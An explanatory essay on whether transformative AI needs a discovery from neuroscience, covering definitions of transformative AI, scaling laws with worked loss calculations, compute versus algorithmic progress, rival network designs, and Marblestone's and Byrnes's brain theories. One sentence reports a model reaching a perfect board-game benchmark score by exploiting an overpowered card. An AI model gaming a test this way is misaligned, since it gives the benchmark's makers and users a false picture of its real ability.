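# Forecasting transformative AI from neuroscience: is a discovery about the brain the missing ingredient?

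## What is being forecast and what could be missing

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, partly because researchers disagree about what today's systems lack. Some think more computing power and steady technical work will supply whatever is missing. Others expect progress to stop short until someone finds a principle that AI researchers don't yet have, and some of them look for it in the brain, the only working example of general intelligence. If they are right, the date of transformative AI depends on how fast people learn how the brain works.

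### Transformative AI and AGI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under its more detailed definition, AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions. The first is that AI could do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists needed to develop a technology that drives such a transition. The second is that AI could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages, for about what it would cost to employ people. The third is that an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition.

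A change comparable to the Industrial Revolution is larger than it may sound. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and found that they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that the comparison gives forecasters no threshold to check against. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal have since offered one. They count AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity by at least three to five times the historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that increases in labour and capital do not explain. In the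 United States it has grown by roughly 1% a year in recent decades, so the threshold there is growth of several percent a year.

The forecast date depends on the definition. Karnofsky's detailed version is largely about what AI can do, while the economists' version is about what has happened to output. Physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption stand between the two. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, the economist Ben Jones treats these as binding constraints on the speed of innovation even when machine intelligence is unlimited.

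Many forecasts instead concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Its definition also varies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities, and explicitly measures human-level AI, not its economic effect. It gives GPT-5 a score of 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories.

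AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological development enormously while lacking many human abilities. Genewein and colleagues also allow that AGI might turn out no more disruptive than the internet or the smartphone. The first possibility matters more for forecasting from neuroscience. If AI lacks an ability that brains have, that counts by definition against its being AGI, but it delays transformative AI only if the work that would transform the economy depends on that ability.

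As of December 2026, AI does some intellectual work at the highest level but fails at some that an ordinary employee can do. Its results include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, according to Genewein and colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee. In robotics, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind model sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz lines with 96% success, but Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroAI and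 Beyond* that no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI also has trouble learning from practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found no improvement over 30 playthroughs. In October GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score on more than half its attempts, but it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) now bans.

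### Brains and artificial networks

A brain computes with neurons. Each of these cells gathers electrical signals from others and sends out a brief pulse, or spike, when the sum of those signals passes a threshold. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. They meet at synapses, where a spike in one neuron releases chemicals that make the next more or less likely to spike. A typical neuron has thousands of synapses, and much of learning consists of changes in their strength. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. Researchers have completed one for the fruit fly but not for a human.

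The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and it does much of the brain's learning and prediction. The regions beneath it evolved earlier and have counterparts in all vertebrates. The brainstem and hypothalamus regulate breathing, hunger and other basic drives. The basal ganglia help to select actions, and neurons in the midbrain release dopamine when an outcome is better than expected. This signal strengthens whatever led to the outcome. So a missing principle "in the brain" could mean at least two things: the way the cortex learns, or the system of drives and rewards that steers its learning.

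An artificial neural network borrows the outline of this and little of the detail. Each unit takes numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The weights play the part of synapses, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training means adjusting them. The designer chooses a loss function, a score for error, and an algorithm works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

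*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step.

Training a large language model (LLM) begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that came next, its loss is −log *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. For this stage, the designer needs a way to recognise success but not an example of the right answer.

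Loss figures that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic discussed in December 2026, reported in Chinese in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show how much this later stage contributes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and about 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, though pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

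Developers then freeze the weights and release the model. As Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains, nothing the model processes afterwards changes the weights, including documents and users' stated preferences. A released model can use its current input and look up stored notes, but it lacks continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from new experience during use without losing what it learned before. A related term is sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. People are much more sample-efficient than LLMs at learning language, because children learn it without reading trillions of words.

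### Compute, engineering and new ideas

Three things can improve an AI system. The first is compute, the amount of calculation used in training or running it. Compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text, so a network of 200 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion fragments needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Scaling means improving AI by training existing kinds of model with more compute and data.

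Engineering is the step-by-step improvement of known methods through better data, training recipes, tools and use of hardware. Its effect is visible in algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. With a newer estimate of sixfold for efficiency, it would be above 22. They attribute the efficiency gains mostly to many small changes and only in small part to breakthroughs. The efficiency estimates measure how much less compute is needed to reach levels of performance that have already been achieved, so they do not prove that a new level can be reached.

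A new idea here means a method or principle that current AI systems lack and that scaling and engineering would not provide. A biological insight is a new idea that someone first learns by studying brains and then builds into AI.

Ideas, compute and engineering depend on each other in practice. The convolutional network, the design behind modern image recognition, could read handwritten digits by the end of the 1980s but made little progress on ordinary photographs for two decades. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained such a network, AlexNet, for about a week on two video-game graphics cards, and it won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The idea was more than twenty years old, and fast chips made it effective. Engineering has since cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of about three each year. So an idea that seems to be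 missing may already have been published and lack only the compute to show its worth.

The line between engineering and a new idea is less clear than the definitions suggest, and continual learning is the best illustration. Zador and colleagues count the inability to learn as animals do among three gaps that they call architectural and think unlikely to close through scaling alone. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, thought that continual learning would need no more than a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, and that ordinary engineering would close every other gap. Genewein and colleagues class continual learning as an evolution of the current paradigm, because a large community is already working on it with the biggest models, though they also report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe will not reach human-level AGI.

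The reasoning models count as engineering, since they came from applying known reinforcement learning to known language models. A rule for changing a model's weights continually without forgetting would be a new idea, unless a few more years of tuning make some present technique good enough. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that AI companies were drilling their models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet, and that a system that learned on the job as people do would make the drilling pointless. (Patel has since shortened the forecast that went with this argument.) The drilling is also engineering, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether enough of it adds up to the economic equivalent of a human learner.

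### Four claims about biological insight

Someone who says that AI needs neuroscience may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The strongest claim is that a biological insight is necessary, so nobody will build transformative AI without one. A single transformative system built without such an insight would refute this. A different claim is that the insight is sufficient, meaning that once researchers have it, they will be able to build transformative AI with the compute and engineering of the day. An insight could be necessary without being sufficient, for instance if AI needs two new ideas and brain research yields only one. A more modest claim is that the insight would help, making transformative AI cheaper or bringing it sooner, though it could also be built in other ways. The last claim is that the first successful route to transformative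 AI will use such an insight. Whether that is true depends as much on how quickly other approaches progress as on anything in the brain.

If a biological insight is necessary for transformative AI, every route to it includes one, including the first to succeed. But the first route could include such an insight even if other routes don't need it. For example, convolutional networks took their layout from findings about the visual cortex and led image recognition for most of the 2010s. By 2020, networks without that layout could match them when trained on enough images.

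Most of the case for neuroscience supports the modest claim that brain research is helpful. Zador and colleagues match each of their three gaps to principles found in nervous systems and conclude that neuroscience has the potential to overcome them. Even if every step of that is right, a mathematician might still overcome the gaps sooner. An older argument starts from the fact that brains exist. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, called the brain a computer made of meat and added that "there is no magic there". This is a good reason to think that machines can in principle do what brains do, but not that copying the brain's methods is the only or quickest way to do it.

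### Four scenarios

If transformative AI arrives, it arrives in one of four ways.

1. **Existing methods suffice.** Scaling and engineering carry today's kinds of system the whole way. Anything that AI took from neuroscience in the past and already uses belongs here.
2. **A new idea from elsewhere.** Existing methods fall short, and researchers find what is missing without neuroscience, through mathematics, computer science or experiments on AI systems. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed are attempting something of this kind at their company Oak Lab. They want agents that learn continuously, and Sutton thinks an algorithm from their own field can cure the forgetting that afflicts networks, as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* relates.
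3. **A biological insight.** Existing methods fall short, and researchers find what is missing by studying brains.
4. **A copied brain.** Engineers record a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, without anyone understanding why it works. They would need a connectome and a good account of how each neuron and synapse behaves, but no theory of intelligence.

Some cases are borderline. If machine-learning researchers invent a method and neuroscientists later recognise it in the cortex, it counts as an idea from elsewhere, because the study of brains did not produce it. If AI agents do the neuroscience, the result still counts as a biological insight. This second case is a realistic possibility. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic developing AI about twice as quickly as a year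 earlier, although AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Similar help from AI could speed up any of the four.

The claim under test is the third scenario, in which scaling and engineering fall short of transformative AI, and the first idea to make up the shortfall is one that researchers learn by studying brains and then build into AI. This claim is much stronger than saying that neuroscience helps, but weaker than saying that neuroscience is necessary, because it allows that another idea would have worked had it come sooner.

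A person's credence in the claim, the probability they assign to it, is therefore a product:

P(biological insight) = P(existing methods fall short) × P(brain research gets there first, given that they do)

Someone who gives the first factor 50% and the second 20% should give the claim 10%, however vividly they can describe what LLMs lack. Different evidence also bears on each factor. The usual measure of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A model's failure to improve over thirty plays of a board game is somewhat more probable if existing methods will fall short than if engineers have yet to work on the problem, so it raises the first factor a little. It doesn't change the second, because the failure is just as probable whether the remedy will come from a neuroscience laboratory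 or a computer science department.

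## The view that more compute and engineering will be enough

On this view, AI companies already have the right methods and only need to use them on a larger scale and with more skill. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the special techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process: training a very large network to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, nobody needs to find a principle of intelligence in the brain, because training will find whatever principles are needed to predict the data.

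### The bitter lesson

The historical argument for this view comes from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton finds the same pattern in several fields over seventy years of research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress slows and a general method that exploits ever cheaper computation overtakes their approach. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what strong players know. In speech recognition, statistical methods and later deep learning displaced hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows. He advises researchers to build in only these because, in his view, the contents of minds are too complex to write down.

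This is a good argument against copying the brain's finished products, such as its particular ways of representing space or objects, but a much weaker one against copying the way the brain learns. A learning rule taken from the cortex would be a general method, and if it made good use of computation, it would be the kind of method Sutton recommends. The essay also doesn't imply that today's learning methods are the right ones. Sutton doesn't believe they are, and is looking for others at Oak Lab.

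*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, adds an argument from biology. The believer cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as a primate brain of its mass should have. Evolution may therefore have reached human intelligence largely by enlarging an existing design. But rodent brains gain far fewer neurons as they grow, so primate brains seem to have a design that scales unusually well. This also fits the view that AI is missing an idea, since greater size helped once the design was right.

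### Scaling laws

Holders of the view have better evidence than history, because the returns to scale are regular enough to put in a formula. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and in 2022 fitted the form now in common use:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

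*L* is the pretraining loss the formula predicts, averaged over fragments of text the model has not seen. *N* is the number of weights in the network, and *D* is the number of fragments it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. The term with *A* is the extra loss due to the network's limited size, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly that loss shrinks as *N* grows. *B* and *b* do the same for limited data. All five constants come from experiments and change with the kind of text and the training recipe.

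Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For a network of 200 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion fragments, the size term is 406.4/(2 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or 0.0584, and the data term is 410.7/(2 × 10¹³)^0.28, or 0.0775. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.0584 + 0.0775 = 1.826. Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply each by √10, about 3.16. The size term then falls to 0.0395, the data term to 0.0561 and the loss to 1.786. The tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by about 2%, but it lowers the part above *E*, which is the only part that training can remove, by 30%.

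Such formulas predict well when the training method stays the same. Patel recounts that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. The formulas are less reliable for identifying the best method or the lowest achievable loss. The 2020 version led developers to make their networks too large for the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues then showed, in 2022, that weights and text should grow at about the same rate. Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted their data and got 1.82 for *E* instead of 1.69, which puts the floor much closer to the losses in the example. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki concedes that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Genewein and colleagues judge that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range,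 but cite cases where simple ones fail.

Under the same formula, if text runs out and *D* stays at 20 trillion, no increase in *N* can bring the loss below 1.69 + 0.0775, or about 1.77. Patel's sceptic stressed this limit in 2023, estimating that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training and 100,000 times more text than seemed to exist. The believer hoped that models would learn from data they generated themselves. The sceptic replied that no one had shown that reinforcement learning increases a model's underlying abilities. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling and better algorithms and hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right.

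So far, the evidence has favored the believer in that exchange. In 2025 Anthropic's Sholto Douglas said in Patel's *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked", with conclusive results in competitive programming and mathematics. Kaplan's figures for Claude follow the same pattern as those for OpenAI's o1 and o3. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index with almost the same pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its own index to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The pretraining formula does not cover any of this progress.

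Pretraining seemed to be stalling for a while. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited growing evidence that it was reaching its limits, and OpenAI's later disclosures make that view understandable. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by only 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. (These losses, all below 1, are for OpenAI's own code, so they aren't comparable with the 1.69 above.) The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on little data.

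If the bend is real, pretraining has not plateaued, but the reason is unclear. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Without such a plot, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lowered the loss by using more compute or by finding methods that reach a lower loss with the same compute. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company mainly credits long-term investment in both research and compute.

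A forecaster can extend the loss curve with some confidence and still have little idea at what loss, if any, AI could do the work that would transform the economy. Pachocki associates fluent conversation with a loss of about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning with 0.91, and groundbreaking mathematics with 0.76. He admits that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the losses beforehand. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

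### Compute or engineering?

People who think existing methods will be enough disagree about whether progress comes mainly from compute or from engineering. If it comes mainly from compute, the forecast depends on chips, electricity and money, whereas progress from engineering could continue for some time after spending levels off.

The evidence once favoured compute over algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year. Growth in compute contributed even more to progress. But the range of uncertainty for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains from 64-fold down to less than 1.5-fold.

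Ho and colleagues (2025) give a later, higher estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. As Epoch AI summarises the result, each year developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability. AI systems soon get nearly everything right on most tests, so no single test can track progress for long. Ho and colleagues therefore put model ability and test difficulty on one scale, using models that had taken several tests to link the tests together. They then compared ability with data on training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

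The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates an even faster gain, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, by tracking the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A commenter on LessWrong objects that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produce most of the effect. Their makers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with much less. The objection's arithmetic seems right to me, and sixfold is the safer figure for progress at the frontier.

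Anthropic's leaders now give engineering most of the credit for AI progress. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research. Notably, Kaplan was lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper. His colleague Sam McCandlish, whose remarks appear in Chinese in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, says outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. If these overestimates have grown over time, studies that rely on them understate the gain in efficiency.

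In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold algorithmic improvement between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time, which explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature added less than another tenfold. They found most of the remainder when they compared two network designs at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, processes text in order and carries a running memory forward. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all LLMs now use, compares each fragment of text directly with the earlier ones. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. When the researchers extrapolated to the largest models, the innovations together explained a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change from LSTMs to transformers.

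This complicates the idea that engineering advances through many small steps. Much of the measured progress up to 2023 came from one new design, the transformer, whose advantage appeared only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network on each fragment of input. It might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Efficiency gains therefore have to be stated for a particular scale. Still, the switch to transformers can't explain much of the sixfold estimate for modern models, because those models were already transformers.

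Small engineering improvements add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. Each one-percent speedup took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. The contest measures time, so some of the gain comes from using the chips more fully, which does not reduce the FLOP needed.

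### Splitting one year's gain

Compute and efficiency multiply each other, and logarithms turn the product into a sum that can be divided. If compute grows by a factor *c* in a year and efficiency by a factor *e*, efficiency's share of the gain is

ln *e* / (ln *c* + ln *e*)

Genewein and colleagues put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the past decade. With a sixfold gain in efficiency, the share is 1.79/(1.39 + 1.79), or 56%. The other estimates give different answers:

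| Source of the efficiency estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Combined gain | Share due to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 12× | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 24× | 56% |
| MIRI, low | 16× | 64× | 67% |
| MIRI, high | 60× | 240× | 75% |

The fourfold figure may be too high for some companies. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were still below that level. If a company's training compute only doubled in a year, a sixfold efficiency gain would account for 72% of the total gain.

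Even so, engineering is less independent of compute than the split suggests, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so that doubling the compute for experiments speeds up progress by 37% with no extra researchers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also treat algorithmic progress as a result of compute investment. They note that compute and the length of the tasks AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If compute drives both parts of the gain, a slowdown in chips or spending would slow engineering progress too.

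Very little of the efficiency gain came from biology. Attention, the transformer's central operation, shares its name with a mental faculty, but Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it in 2014 to help translation programs pick out the relevant words. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text came from fitting curves to the results of training runs. Better optimisers came from numerical mathematics, and low-precision arithmetic came from chip design. Reinforcement learning is the main exception, but its roots in the psychology of animal learning are decades old.

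This record is evidence against brain research supplying the next large gain, but weaker evidence than it may seem. Efficiency studies compare one neural network with another, so they leave out whatever ideas about the brain contributed to the invention of neural networks. They would also largely miss an idea that made a new kind of task possible, because they cover only performance already achieved.

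### Do rival designs show that only scale matters?

Another argument is that performance depends mainly on scale and hardly on design, because models designed very differently from the transformer predict text about as well at similar size. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, keeps a compact running summary of the text and learns what to put in it. RWKV, introduced by Bo Peng and colleagues the same year, can train on a whole text in parallel like a transformer and then run step by step like an LSTM. The xLSTM of Maximilian Beck and colleagues (2024) is an LSTM with a larger memory and better control over what it stores. All three handle long texts with less computation than a transformer, and their inventors reported that they predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size, or somewhat better.

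Closer comparisons partly support this. Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) trained networks of 8 billion weights on the same data. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying from their input and learning from examples in it. A hybrid, mostly Mamba with a few attention layers, beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Developers have since released similar hybrids, including Nvidia's Nemotron-H in 2025. These improvements are useful, but none has changed what language models can do in the way that scale and reinforcement learning have.

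But the older LSTM design did not keep up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on Gundlach and colleagues, concludes that replacing it made a huge difference that grows with scale. Comparing only the designs that survived would misleadingly suggest that design doesn't matter.

Designs whose losses seem to "match" can also differ a lot in efficiency. In the worked example above, a design that halved the size term would lower the loss from 1.826 to 1.797. A reader could easily mistake that 1.6% difference for a tie, but getting the same reduction from scale would take about five times the compute. The losses of good and mediocre designs converge because every model that predicts the same text approaches the same floor.

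The more serious reply is that all these designs may share one limitation. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM change how a network carries information from one part of a text to another. Like the transformer, they still learn to predict the next fragment of text, train on an enormous collection of it, adjust their weights gradually and have those weights frozen before release. If what AI lacks lies in any of these shared features, all four designs lack it. Patel's sceptic suspects the gradual adjustment. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system sees the night sky differently at once, while a network has to encounter the same fact many times in many contexts before it can use it freely. Similar performance among the designs is about as likely whether that suspicion is right or wrong, so it is almost no evidence either way.

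Someone who expects engineering to be enough can answer that developers may work around a shared limitation without removing it. For example, reinforcement learning has eased the shortage of training text. That success raises the chance that developers will get past the next obstacle in a similar way. However, it came first in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer, and much of the work in an economy can't be checked this way.

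## The view that the missing idea is in the brain

People improve at many tasks that no computer can check. Nobody marks each sentence a child speaks or each sauce an apprentice cook makes, yet both get better, so the brain must do some of the scoring itself. Adam Marblestone, who runs the science nonprofit Convergent Research, suspects that AI lacks this internal scoring. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the more important gap is the cortex's learning algorithm. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer maker Palm and later the research company Numenta, points instead to the way the cortex stores thousands of models of the world side by side.

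### Many evolved loss functions

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025), Patel asked how people can do so much more than LLMs after seeing so much less data. Marblestone, who once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, answered by listing the parts of a learning system: its architecture, the rule that changes its connections, its starting state, and the loss and reward functions that define its task. AI researchers prefer simple loss functions, such as the error in predicting the next fragment of text. Marblestone's "personal hunch" is that evolution produced many complicated ones, which differ between brain areas, switch on at different stages of development, and would together form a curriculum.

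In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, Marblestone argues that evolution had to supply intermediate rewards because a reward for surviving or reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything. Young squirrels attend to acorns, and human infants attend to faces and voices. These differences could explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

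The best evidence for elaborate internal rewards comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on a memory and on the social setting, and no outside teacher provides it. This makes the hunch biologically plausible, but it doesn't show that such rewards make human intelligence general.

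AI companies also write many reward functions, one for each skill they train. If the brain's advantage lies only in the number and variety of its rewards, engineers could match it without neuroscience. The hunch requires a new idea only if the brain can do something that a hand-written reward can't, such as scoring a situation that nobody foresaw. Marblestone also grants that LLMs have learned language without any drive to make eye contact or copy their elders. At least some of the drives that guide human learning are therefore unnecessary for a system that starts from text.

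### Predicting anything from anything

Marblestone also considers a possibility about the cortex itself. An LLM learns to predict in one direction. It treats the probability of a text of *n* fragments as a product,

*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *p*(*x*₁) · *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · … · *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

and each factor is the probability of one fragment given those before it. The cortex may instead learn to predict any subset of its inputs from any other:

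*p*(*x*_A | *x*_B), for any separate groups A and B

Each variable can then be known, predicted or ignored. Three variables, such as the sight of a spider, the word "spider" and a flinch, allow 12 different predictions, and ten variables allow 57,002.

Marblestone's example is the sentence "the quick brown fox … the lazy dog" with two words missing from the middle. In principle, an LLM can already find the missing words by comparing the probabilities that its product formula gives to every complete sentence that fits. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, filling two gaps this way means comparing 10 billion sentences. LLMs still learn to fill gaps fairly well in practice, as a by-product of predicting what comes next.

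The benefit to an animal could be large. One area of cortex could predict sound from sight, and another could predict a laugh or a racing heart. The brain might not need a separate mechanism for planning. If its model includes both actions and rewards, it could hold "high reward" fixed and infer the actions that would lead to it.

Patel suggested hiding random parts of the data during training and making the network fill them in. "That may be the way," Marblestone replied. This training task is not a missing idea, because models have already been trained on it. Google's BERT did this with 15% of the fragments in its training text in 2018. In 2022 OpenAI researchers taught ordinary left-to-right models to fill gaps by moving the middle of some documents to the end, with no measurable harm to normal prediction.

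The missing idea might be a way of using the model. A network trained to fill in certain gaps does well on similar gaps, whereas a fully general system would let the rest of the brain choose, at the moment of use, what to treat as known. Statisticians have general methods for this, but they draw many samples and are slow. Perception takes a fraction of a second, so the brain probably relies on trained shortcuts too, as Marblestone concedes. He adds that nobody knows what the cortex predicts, or whether it learns by anything like the algorithm that trains artificial networks.

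### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes has the most detailed theory of how the brain's scoring works, set out in an online series that he revised in January 2026. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain by whether each part is useful before it has learned anything. More than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia, starts out producing signals that help the animal no more than random ones would. Byrnes calls this the learning subsystem. Genes provide its learning rules and large-scale wiring, but all its useful content comes from experience.

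The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, calls it the steering subsystem and compares it to the parts of a company's software that encode specific business rules. For example, one rule raises goosebumps when the animal is cold, and another makes food more rewarding and reduces fertility when it is undernourished. Some of these rules act directly on the body, while others send rewards and error signals to the learning subsystem.

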